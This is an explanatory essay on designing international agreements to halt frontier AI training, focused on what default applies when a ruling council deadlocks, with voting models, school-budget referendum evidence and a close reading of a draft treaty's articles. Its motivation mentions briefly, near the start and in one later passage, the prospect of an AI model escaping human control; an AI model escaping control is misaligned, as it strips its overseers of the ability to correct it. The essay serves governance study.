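# Choosing the Default Outcome When a Ruling on an AI Training Halt Deadlocks

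## What is decided when a ruling on an AI halt deadlocks?

An AI training halt is an order to developers to stop training a more capable model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. Training uses thousands of specialised chips. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come mostly from companies in the United States and China.

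Some researchers want states to agree on conditions under which frontier AI training must stop, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for at least a slowdown. They fear that people could use a sufficiently capable model to make biological weapons, or that humans could lose control of such a model. Under such an agreement, a ruling body has to decide whether the conditions hold, and it may fail to reach a decision. Negotiators can include a default in the agreement, which settles in advance what happens to the training if the body does not decide.

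### Triggers, findings and the bodies that make them

A capability trigger is a level of model ability at which developers must stop specified training. The ability might be guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon, or doing AI research without human help. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and finds thresholds for international oversight ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

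States would seldom deadlock over a count of operations, so long as inspectors can see the chips, but the count is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes particularly dangerous, and they estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 3 × 10²³ in a year and 10²³ in two, so a fixed limit would soon allow models that its drafters meant to stop. A capability trigger avoids this problem because it refers to the ability itself, but somebody has to judge whether a model has that ability.

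A halt finding is a formal ruling that a model has reached the trigger, so the specified training must stop. Two bodies could take part in the ruling, a technical body of experts that tests models and reports on them, and a council of member states that votes on the finding. Both appear in the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body could also pause a training run on its own if its monitoring turned up something alarming. Scholefield and colleagues would give the power to pause to a network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan. Experts can split just as governments can, so a default matters in either design, though the clearest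 case is a council that votes on a technical body's report.

That report may well support two readings, because the science of evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, is immature. Changing the wording of the prompts can shift a model's score a lot, and no tester can foresee every way a model might do harm. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe in some respect if it fails a test of the relevant dangerous ability, but is not necessarily dangerous if it passes, since answering questions about biology is a long way from helping a novice make a weapon. If the technical body reports that a model passed nearly every biology test, one council member may conclude that a trigger has been reached, and another that the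 model is merely good at exams. Righetti's remedy is a test direct enough to persuade anybody, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could actually make a weapon, but the training run may finish before the trial does.

Council members would be influenced by their interests as well as by how they read the evidence. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that some countries gain more than others from fast AI development, and that AI companies know far more about their models than governments and international bodies do. A council could therefore split over a report even if its experts had made no mistakes.

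### No international body has this power today

The United Nations has two AI bodies, and neither can order a developer to do anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that a review in 2027 or 2028 might give them "more teeth", by which he meant a start on norms and principles. Nighat Dad, who served on the panel, said the power to slow or stop AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

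The governments that matter most do not agree that anyone else should have control over them. On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on the technology their companies build. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That same week, a summit between the US and Chinese leaders produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described these steps as short of a major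 breakthrough.

The United States and China still disagreed in November. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in China that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control. In an essay summarised in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses is the easiest, shared testing before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves is harder still. Binding rulings on a halt would probably be at least as hard to agree on as the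 speed limit. No one has signed such an agreement, so for now the choice of default is a question of how to design one.

### Deadlock and the two defaults

A council deadlocks when it neither adopts nor rejects a halt finding by the votes its rules require. For example, if seven states sit on the council and it takes five votes either to adopt or to reject a finding, a four-to-three split in either direction is a deadlock.

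Continue-by-default means training goes on unless the council votes to stop it. Halt-by-default means training stops, or stays stopped, unless the council votes to let it continue. In formal models of voting, the default is called the reversion point, and whoever writes the proposal can exploit members' dislike of the default.

Under halt-by-default, training can continue until some event opens the question of a halt, and the choice of that event matters nearly as much as the default. If a request from any member is enough, one government can freeze training by asking, but if the rules require a report from the technical body, a government that wants a halt must wait for the experts to find a problem.

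The choice of default is related to a dispute over who bears the burden of proof, but the two are separate. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they step in. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with the view of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who think that developers should have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms do in other high-risk industries, though they admit that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The first view corresponds only loosely to continue-by-default, and the second to halt-by-default, because a burden of proof concerns what ought to persuade each member, while a default determines the result when too few members are persuaded. A council could demand proof of safety from developers and still let training continue whenever its members disagree about the proof.

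### Starting a halt, keeping it, lifting it

The council rules on a halt at three points, and a default applies at each. It must decide whether to start a halt after the technical body reports, whether to keep the halt in force when it expires or comes up for review, and whether to lift it when a developer or government asks, perhaps because new safety methods have removed the danger. Keeping and lifting are easy to confuse, but a review happens on a set date whether or not anything has changed, while the council considers lifting a halt only when someone brings a case.

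Negotiators can choose a different default for each stage of a halt. For example, an agreement could stop training as soon as the technical body reports a trigger, and keep it stopped unless the council votes otherwise. The halt would lapse after ninety days unless the council renewed it (a sunset clause). Anyone who wanted to resume earlier could apply, and the halt would stand if the council could not agree on the application. This agreement would have halt-by-default at the start and for early lifting, and continue-by-default at renewal. MIRI's draft mixes defaults on a smaller scale, for changes to its thresholds. The head of the technical body can make an emergency change at once, but after thirty days the change needs the council's approval.

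The default for lifting a halt may govern training for far longer than the default for starting one. Scher and colleagues suggest these possible conditions for ending restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superhuman systems, and strong controls on misuse. Council members could dispute any one of these for years, and the default would apply throughout.

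### A default works as a voting threshold

Return to the council of seven and write the two defaults as voting rules. Continue-by-default becomes "halt only if five vote for it". Halt-by-default becomes "halt unless five vote to continue". If all seven members vote, either to halt or to continue, the results are these:

| Votes to halt | Votes to continue | "Halt only if five vote for it" | "Halt unless five vote to continue" |
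|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 | training stops | training stops |
| 4 | 3 | training goes on | training stops |
| 3 | 4 | training goes on | training stops |
| 0 to 2 | 5 to 7 | training goes on | training goes on |

The rules give different results only in the two middle rows, which are the deadlocks. Under "halt only if five vote for it", three members can prevent a halt, because the other four are one vote short. Under "halt unless five vote to continue", three members can keep a halt in place for the same reason. Three is the size of the blocking group, the smallest set of members that can prevent a decision. When everyone votes, "halt unless five vote to continue" is the same rule as "halt if three want it".

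Suppose a council has *n* members and a decision takes *q* votes. Under continue-by-default, a halt needs *q* supporters. Under halt-by-default, it needs *n* − *q* + 1, enough to block a decision to continue. With seven members and five votes required, a halt needs five supporters under continue-by-default and three under halt-by-default. If a decision takes a bare majority of four, a halt needs four supporters under either default, since 7 − 4 + 1 = 4. If it takes all seven votes, a halt needs seven supporters under continue-by-default and only one under halt-by-default. The gap between the defaults widens as the council requires more votes for a decision, so negotiators should consider the voting threshold and the default together.

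All of this assumes that everyone votes. Suppose two members vote to halt, four vote to continue and one abstains. Under "halt if three vote for it", training goes on because only two did. Under "halt unless five vote to continue", training stops because only four did, so the abstention has the same effect as a vote to halt. The reverse happens under "continue unless five vote to halt". With four votes to halt, two to continue and one abstention, training goes on, so the abstention has the same effect as a vote to continue. An absence has the same effect as an abstention.

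Drafters can reduce the effect of abstentions by counting a share of the votes cast. If a decision needs two thirds of those voting, four votes to continue against two to halt are enough, and the abstention isn't counted. Delay is harder to prevent. The technical body may report late, members may ask for another round of tests, or the chair may never call the vote. There are then no votes to count, and training goes on under continue-by-default and stays stopped under halt-by-default. Unless the agreement sets a deadline, it is unclear whether the council is still deciding or has failed to decide.

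### A council of two

MIRI's draft starts with a council of two states, the United States and China, which decides by unanimous consensus. Here *n* and *q* are both 2, so the blocking group is a single state. The default determines the outcome every time the two states disagree, and has no effect otherwise.

Either state can prevent a halt under continue-by-default. If the United States is convinced that a model has reached the trigger but China is not, training continues in both countries. Under halt-by-default, either state can impose a halt on both, provided that the opening event has occurred. A state can secure the default outcome without voting against a ruling, simply by not attending.

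The default for starting a halt can differ from the default for continuing one. For example, either state could start a halt, which would lapse after ninety days unless both renewed it. A worried state would then have ninety days to persuade the other. The drafters would need to bar second findings on old evidence, or that state could reopen the same question once the halt lapsed.

Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that its members can modify the agreement quickly. Size also matters because a larger council has more ways to disagree. Two states can vote on a halt in four ways, and they disagree in two of them. With three states, six of the eight possible combinations of votes contain a disagreement, and with five states, thirty of thirty-two do. Governments do not vote at random, so these fractions are not probabilities, but under a consensus rule each new member is one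 more state that can trigger the default.

### Grounds for choosing between the defaults

Halting by default makes a false alarm (a halt to training that was not dangerous) more likely, while continuing by default makes a missed danger more likely, so the choice depends partly on how harmful each mistake is. It also depends on how members behave once they know the rule. A government that gains from a deadlock has a reason to stall, so a default that looks sensible when everyone votes promptly may do badly when they don't. A halt also affects states unequally. It may preserve the advantage of the leading state, whose developers have the most capable models, if lagging states have to stop too, but may erode that advantage if they don't.

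States will work out these effects before they sign, and a default that keeps the United States or China out of the agreement would leave most frontier training untouched. Even after signing, a state with the chips on its territory may reject the outcome the default produces, and the other members would then need some way to enforce the order to stop.

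## How does the default change what a vote can pass?

A default settles the outcome when a vote fails, but it also affects which proposals can pass, because members compare each proposal with what they would get by rejecting it. In the council of seven, members could choose only between halting and continuing. If an agreement also let the council adopt partial limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs, whoever writes the proposal could ask for more from members who dislike the default.

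### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the standard model of this bargaining, based on local referendums in which American voters approve public spending. A proposer, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and is the only person who can put a figure on the ballot, which makes them the "agenda setter". Voters decide once. If a majority approves, the figure becomes the budget, and otherwise spending goes to the reversion point, a level that the law fixes in advance and the proposer cannot change, such as last year's budget or zero.

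Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. In the simplest version, a voter minds a dollar too much as much as a dollar too little. Let *m* be the ideal of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their ideals. Let *q* be the reversion point (not the *q* votes in the earlier formula), and suppose that *q* is below *m*. The median voter accepts any budget at least as close to *m* as *q* is, so the highest acceptable budget is as far above *m* as *q* is below it, at *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. Everyone whose ideal is above *m* accepts that budget too, so it passes. A higher budget fails because it loses the median voter and everyone whose ideal is below *m*.

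If the median voter wants to spend $1,000 a pupil and the reversion point is $800, the superintendent can get $1,200. If the reversion point is zero, the superintendent can get $2,000, because the median voter would rather pay double than see the school close. "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat", Romer and Rosenthal write. Each dollar cut from the reversion point raises the most that can pass by a dollar, and at that maximum the median voter is no better off than if the vote had failed. If the reversion point is $1,000 or more, no increase can pass.

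The superintendent's power also depends on being the only one who can propose a budget. If anyone could propose one, *m* would beat every other budget in a majority vote, but voters cannot hold out for *m* when nobody will offer it. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, paradoxically, that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the school would then stay open after a "no" vote and the superintendent could no longer threaten them with its closure.

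### Five states and a scale from 0 to 10

The same reasoning applies to an AI halt if the council can choose how much training to permit. In this invented example, 0 is a full halt and 10 is no limit. The reversion point is 0 under halt-by-default and 10 under continue-by-default, though an agreement could also set a partial limit as its default. Five states have ideal levels of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so the median is 4. One of them writes the proposal, which needs three votes to pass. The proposer gets its ideal level if a majority would accept it, and otherwise the level closest to it that a majority would accept.

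| Default | A majority accepts | Proposer at 1 obtains | Proposer at 4 obtains | Proposer at 9 obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full halt) | 0 to 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | only 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 (no limit) | 0 to 10 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

With a default of 0, the state at 9 proposes 8. The states at 7 and 9 prefer 8 to 0. The state at 4 is equally far from both, and it accepts because the model counts an indifferent voter as a "yes". If the state at 9 had proposed 9, the state at 4 would have voted "no" and all training would have stopped. With a default of 3, the state at 4 is only one step from the default, so it accepts nothing above 5. When the state at 9 writes the text, the stricter default therefore leads to a looser limit.

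The state at 1 gains in the same way from a default of 10. The state at 4 prefers even a full halt to unlimited training, so a proposal of 1 passes by three votes to two. With a default of 3, the same proposer can't move the limit.

The states that most dislike the default have the strongest reason to write a proposal. Under halt-by-default, the state at 1 is nearly content, while the state at 9 badly wants a text that permits training. Under continue-by-default, their positions are reversed. If the unhappiest state is the only proposer each time, the outcome is 8 under halt-by-default and 1 under continue-by-default, the opposite of what each default's supporters would expect. If any member can offer an amendment, the state at 4 can propose 4, which beats every alternative under either default. An agreement that sets a default therefore also needs rules on who may write proposals and whether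 others may amend them.

A state that wants loose limits might argue for halt-by-default if it expects to write the text, because it would get 8, compared with 5 under a default of 3. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that American government agencies had a similar preference. Congress was then considering a bill to cut waste by reviewing every federal programme from a base of zero at least once every five years. Romer and Rosenthal thought this would strengthen any agency whose programme a majority would never let lapse, since the agency could make Congress choose between a bigger budget and no programme. A sunset clause on an AI halt could have the same effect. If most members dread the return to unlimited training when the halt expires, whoever drafts the renewal can make it stricter than they would like.

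### Two vetoes and the gridlock interval

In a council of two, such as the United States and China under the MIRI draft, both states must accept a proposal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that their ideals are 3 and 7 and either may propose.

| Default | State at 3 accepts | State at 7 accepts | If the state at 3 proposes | If the state at 7 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full halt) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 3 | 6 |
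| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 (no limit) | 0 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 | 7 |

A default of 0 allows outcomes from 3 to 6, depending on who proposes, and a default of 10 allows outcomes from 4 to 7. A default of 5 produces gridlock because the state at 3 wants less training and the state at 7 wants more, so neither can offer a change that the other will accept. Any default from 3 to 7 also produces gridlock. This range is called the gridlock interval, an idea that Krehbiel applied to the US Congress in *Pivotal Politics*. A bill there needs either the president's signature or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and it usually needs three fifths of the Senate to end a filibuster. The decisive member is therefore the one who completes the larger majority, not the one in the middle. Magazinnik points out in an MIT course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, that a moderate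 status quo is hard to move, while an extreme one allows a large swing to the other side.

A supermajority rule also creates a gridlock interval, without giving anyone a formal veto. If the five states need four votes instead of three, raising the limit requires the support of the state at 3, because only the state at 1 can be left out. Lowering it requires the support of the state at 7. The gridlock interval therefore runs from 3 to 7, as it does with two veto holders at those points. When three votes are required, the interval is the single point 4, and when all five are required, it runs from 1 to 9. Requiring more votes also weakens an extreme proposer. Under a default of 0, the state at 9 can pass a limit of 8 when it needs three votes, but only 6 when it needs four.

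In the two-state example, the choice of proposer matters more than the default. Switching from halt-by-default to continue-by-default raises the outcome by one point, while switching the proposer raises it by three. The default can matter more than the proposer when the states are further apart. With ideals of 1 and 9, a default of 0 leads to an outcome of 1 or 2, depending on who proposes, and a default of 10 leads to 8 or 9. The default then accounts for seven points and the proposer for one, so both powers have reason to care about the default if they expect to disagree this much. If a veto holder wants no limit at all, a default of 10 falls inside the gridlock interval and the council cannot change it. The council also cannot change a default of 0 if a veto holder wants a full halt.

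The evidence for the gridlock interval is mixed. Krehbiel's theory implies that Congress should pass fewer important laws when the interval is wide, but Gray and Jenkins (2019), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, acknowledge that this prediction had not found strong support. They attribute this to tests that counted laws that did not divide members along ideological lines, even though the theory is entirely about ideology.

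The states that govern Antarctica decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this process. In the model, the member least willing to let a proposal pass sets the limit on how demanding it can be, however many members oppose it. The paper also compares 366 proposals made to the Antarctic Treaty's meetings since 1991. Members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals to create new ones. In 2025, for example, members adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing over special protection for the species. Most of the proposals for new arrangements that failed to pass were deferred or agreed without a formal instrument, and open rejection was rare. This pattern fits a council that finds it hard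 to leave its default, but the records do not show what each state wanted, and revisions may simply be less controversial.

### School budgets in Oregon and New York

School budgets provide a more direct test, because the default differed from place to place and, in one state, changed. Romer and Rosenthal suggested studying Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain amount without asking voters. That amount was based on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Anything more needed a referendum. Districts that had spent little in 1916 therefore had a low reversion point decades later, whatever their voters wanted by then, and in many it was too low to keep the schools open.

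*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that schools in some districts did close for several months after voters refused the money. Of the 111 districts in the paper's sample that held budget elections in 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth.

If the model is right, districts whose schools would close if a referendum failed should spend more than districts whose schools could stay open. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) summarize Oregon research that found they did, by an estimated 15% per pupil. Districts that held no referendum spent over 99% of what they could spend without one, as officials who wanted large budgets would. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied referendums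 from 1981 to 1986 and concluded that large districts used the implicit threat of closure to get more than the median voter wanted.

These studies compare different districts, which may differ in unmeasured ways. In 1987 Oregon changed the default itself. Under a new "safety net", a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1987) reported that 19 districts fell back on the safety net after levy defeats that August, and another 18 after elections on 15 September. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the years before 1987 with the safety-net years, 1987 to 1990, and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.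 This is the best evidence that a default affects what passes, because the districts and the kind of referendum stayed the same while the default changed. However, other changes in Oregon during those years could also have affected the results.

New York's default was mild. A district whose voters refused its budget could adopt a "contingency" budget, which paid for teachers and administrators but might cut extras such as interschool sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in the 1975–76 school year, each of which had to hold at least one referendum. The first budget failed in 142 districts. Of these, 120 tried again and 65 succeeded. In all, 60 districts ended up on contingency budgets.

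Voters clearly limited what officials could ask for. Proposing 11% more than a typical district of the same kind would spend lowered the expected "yes" vote from 53.4% to 49.8%, enough to defeat the budget. The average "yes" vote on the first try was 63.9% in districts with fewer than 3,000 pupils and 49.9% in those with more than 6,000. The researchers concluded that this difference arose mainly because large districts contain a wider range of opinions, so the close votes there are weak evidence that officials were asking for as much as voters would bear. They also found no important differences in spending between districts with contingency budgets and those without. They could not measure the reversion point in districts whose budgets passed, which makes New York a much weaker test of the default than Oregon.

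Romer and colleagues also used their New York estimates to simulate higher voting thresholds. Requiring 60% approval would cut spending across the state by about 5%, and requiring two thirds would cut it by about 9%. Likewise, in the five-state council, raising the threshold from three votes to four cut what the state at 9 could get.

### A yes-or-no ruling

A school budget can be any number of dollars, but a halt finding is either yes or no. If the council can choose only 0 (halt) or 10 (continue), a proposer has nothing to adjust. The states at 1, 3 and 4 are closer to 0 and vote to halt, while the states at 7 and 9 vote to continue. With three votes required, training stops under either default. With four required, the council deadlocks, and the default determines the outcome.

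Suppose the agreement also lets the council adopt a partial limit of 5. Under halt-by-default, the states at 3, 4, 7 and 9 prefer 5 to a full halt, so the limit passes with four votes. Under continue-by-default, the states at 1, 3, 4 and 7 prefer 5 to no limit, so it passes again. With this option, both defaults lead to the same result. The power to adopt partial limits may therefore matter more than the choice of default when states disagree moderately.

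Drafters might allow partial limits without meaning to. A halt finding stops "specified training", so a proposer who can choose which training to specify, or how long the halt lasts, can make the text stricter or looser and use members' dislike of the default to get it passed.

The distance assumption is also less plausible for AI than for schools. A voter who wants to spend $1,000 a pupil probably finds $1,200 somewhat worse and $1,400 worse still. But a government that believes a model above some level could escape human control may think every limit above 5 is equally disastrous. Under halt-by-default, such a government would refuse 6 even if its ideal were 3, so the formula would overstate what a proposer could get. Romer and Rosenthal's broader result is safer because it requires only that each voter has one ideal and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction.

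### When members don't know what the others will accept

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer knows every voter's preferences, but their later work on Oregon undermined this assumption. Ladha and colleagues concluded that neither officials nor voters behaved as if they had full information, and that officials did not seem to learn from failed votes. Many voters also seemed unaware of state aid, so they thought the reversion point was lower than it was, which strengthened the officials' threat.

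Uncertainty can also weaken a proposer. In the earlier example with two states and a default of 0, suppose the state at 7 thinks the other's ideal is equally likely to be 2 or 3. A state at 3 would accept 6, but a state at 2 would accept no more than 4. If the proposer asks for 6, half the time the other state accepts and the outcome is one step from the proposer's ideal. The other half, the other state refuses, training stops, and the outcome is seven steps away, for an average of four. If the proposer asks for 4, the other state always accepts and the outcome is three steps away, so the proposer should ask for 4.

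A proposer can also offer a range and let the other side choose. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, proved that this is often the best strategy when the proposer does not know the veto holder's preferred outcome and fears a refusal. Under plausible conditions, the best range runs from the default to the proposer's preferred outcome. The veto holder then often gets exactly what it wants, and most of the proposer's advantage disappears. For an AI halt, this could mean letting the other state choose any limit between a full halt and the proposer's preferred cap.

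A different problem arises when the proposer knows more about the proposal than the state that has to approve it, as the government of a leading state probably would about its own companies' models. The approving state should then ask why the proposer chose this text over the alternatives. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which the proposer has eight possible policies and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the one on offer. Proposals that help both sides come up about 84% of the time. A responder who can judge them accepts these, but a responder who can't judge them accepts only about 17% of all proposals, because the one on offer might be bad for it. Overall, about 34% pass, so the default would apply far more often than the members' real interests require.

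In that model, both sides can gain if the responder is more likely to be able to judge proposals. A technical body that reports to every member could help a council in this way, if the proposer does not control what the body sees. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a proposer who can design the test whose results the veto holder will see. If the two sides are likely to disagree enough, the proposer gains by choosing a test that reveals only part of the truth. A leading state that could decide which evaluations the technical body ran would have a similar advantage.

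### When governments can bargain over more than one vote

Governments, unlike a town's voters and its superintendent, can negotiate with each other. Eavey and Miller's *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (1983) found in laboratory experiments that a person with sole control over proposals could bargain with the voters but could not impose the outcome that person liked best. Proposals that follow the formula and leave the other side barely better off than under the default may be the hardest to pass.

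Evidence from the European Union supports the same conclusion. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, reviewed a comparison of models on 66 legislative proposals. Models based on the formal voting rules predicted the outcomes worst. The best model averaged the members' positions, weighted by each member's power and how much it cared about the issue. Members preferred unanimity even when a majority could overrule the rest, partly because they expected to need each other's help later. If the five states had equal power and cared equally, this model would predict an outcome of 4.8 under either default.

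Linking AI to other issues could also make the default less important. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposer who can make a series of proposals before a deadline, adapting each to the result of the last vote. If the decision involves enough separate issues, or if the proposer can add payments to members, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default. With payments and simple majority voting, three rounds are enough. The result typically fails when members are deciding a single question, such as how much training to allow, and the payments result requires that no member has a veto. A council that voted by majority and could combine training limits with access to chips or trade might fall under the control of whoever wrote its proposals. A council where the United States and China each held a veto would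 be much less exposed to this.

The European comparison is probably too reassuring for an AI council. EU governments pass laws together all year, and a government that gives way on one can expect a favour on another. Members of a council that ruled on a halt once every few years would have fewer chances to trade favours, and a government that believed its security was at stake would have less reason to make concessions to earn goodwill.

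## What do current AI treaty drafts and bills say should happen?

The most detailed text that negotiators could use to set a default for an AI halt is the fifteen-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has different defaults for different decisions. Its November 2025 rules still seem to be current, because MIRI described the same rules in a May 2026 summary and Scher and colleagues made the same proposal in a conference paper that July.

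Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training starts. Their draft therefore limits the size of training runs and has no capability trigger, so the council never has to make a halt finding about a large run. The halt starts when the agreement does, and the council decides only whether to change it.

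### The ban on large training runs

Article III requires consensus in the council of the United States and China and sets the default: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." Either state can therefore keep the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in place indefinitely. Amendments also need consensus, and the agreement has no end date. A conference would review the agreement every three years, but if it ended in disagreement, nothing would change. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

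The same rule stops the council from tightening the ban when one state objects. If the council deadlocked, the numerical limits would stay the same, but they would in effect permit more capable models every year as training methods improved. The draft also restricts research into better methods, which should slow this. The "no change" rule is therefore halt-by-default when a state wants to loosen the limit, but closer to continue-by-default when a state wants to tighten it.

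The thirty-day emergency changes can partly make up for this. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can use them to alter the limits on training runs, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. A change ends after thirty days if one state refuses to approve it or if both stay silent. Article III does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31, though either state could probably veto it.

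Ordinary technical changes may instead stand unless somebody objects, since Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions and methods subject to the council's veto. On that reading, if both governments ignored the technical body, an ordinary tightening would survive but an emergency tightening would lapse. Article III makes this less clear because it describes the technical body as "proposing" such changes. A real treaty would need to specify whether silence counts as consent.

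### Permission to train

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower figure in about a week and the upper one in two years. Before such a run starts, the government responsible must give the technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total operations. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes.

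This is a strict version of halt-by-default because the inspectors have no deadline. A run that one side neither approves nor rejects doesn't start. The rule also covers every country that joins, so if France joined, a French company would need signatures from both American and Chinese inspectors.

Several other articles resolve uncertainty in favour of stopping. If the technical body concludes that it cannot tell whether chips are doing something prohibited, the owner must switch them off. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the technical body is satisfied. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a government that broke the limits could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose.

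Sales of AI chips between members have a "presumption of approval", while sales to outsiders have a "presumption of denial". Sales of chip-making equipment have no presumption of approval, even between members, and need the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long each lasts. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country could join, use the equipment to build a chip industry and then withdraw.

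The Director-General can also exempt activities judged safe, such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, even when they need runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Either state can veto an exemption, so the ordinary limits apply by default.

### Pausing a run that has started

The technical body's pause order is the closest thing in the draft to a halt finding. It can stop a training run, or a whole class of runs, until the body considers them safe to continue. This seems to let experts stop training without waiting for the council.

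However, Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for pause orders. Suppose an American company is training a model that American and Chinese inspectors approved, and the technical body pauses the run after seeing signs that the model could help make a biological weapon. If the United States vetoes the pause, the training can probably resume. China could have refused permission before the run began, but the draft has no procedure for Chinese inspectors to withdraw it later.

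If the United States accepts the pause and the technical body decides two months later that training is safe to resume, China can veto that decision too, because it also comes from the technical body. The run then stays paused. Each state can therefore block both the start and the end of a pause. Read this way, the draft lets training continue by default when the states deadlock over starting a pause, and keeps it halted by default when they deadlock over lifting one, though Scher and colleagues may not have intended either default.

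A lawyer could instead argue that Article IV overrides the general veto, because it specifically states that a pause lasts until the technical body considers the run safe. The commentary on Article III makes that argument harder, because it says the technical body can decide quickly but any council member can veto its decisions. One sentence stating whether a veto suspends a pause order would remove the doubt.

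The table lists the main defaults on the reading that the veto applies to everything the technical body does.

| Decision | Who decides | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Change the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Council, by consensus | The ban stays as written |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Council, by consensus | The change lapses |
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run doesn't start |
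| Exempt a safe activity | Director-General, subject to veto | The ordinary limits apply |
| Pause a run | Technical body, subject to veto | The run continues |
| Resume a paused run | Technical body, subject to veto | The run stays paused |
| Inspect a suspected site | Council, by consensus | No inspection takes place |
| Rule that a member broke the agreement | Council, by consensus | There is no ruling |
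| Take protective action | Any member, acting alone | The action can go ahead |

### Inspections, disputes and acting alone

The last three rows come from Articles X to XII, which cover suspected cheating. A member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and if the council agrees by consensus, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Nothing in the draft makes a suspected member stand aside, so the United States could block an inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site. Challenge inspections would therefore work best against members without a council seat. The United States and China would still have their own satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both.

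When one member accuses another, the accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this pace will persuade worried states to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the council has no deadline for its ruling, and an accused government that sits on the council can block a ruling altogether.

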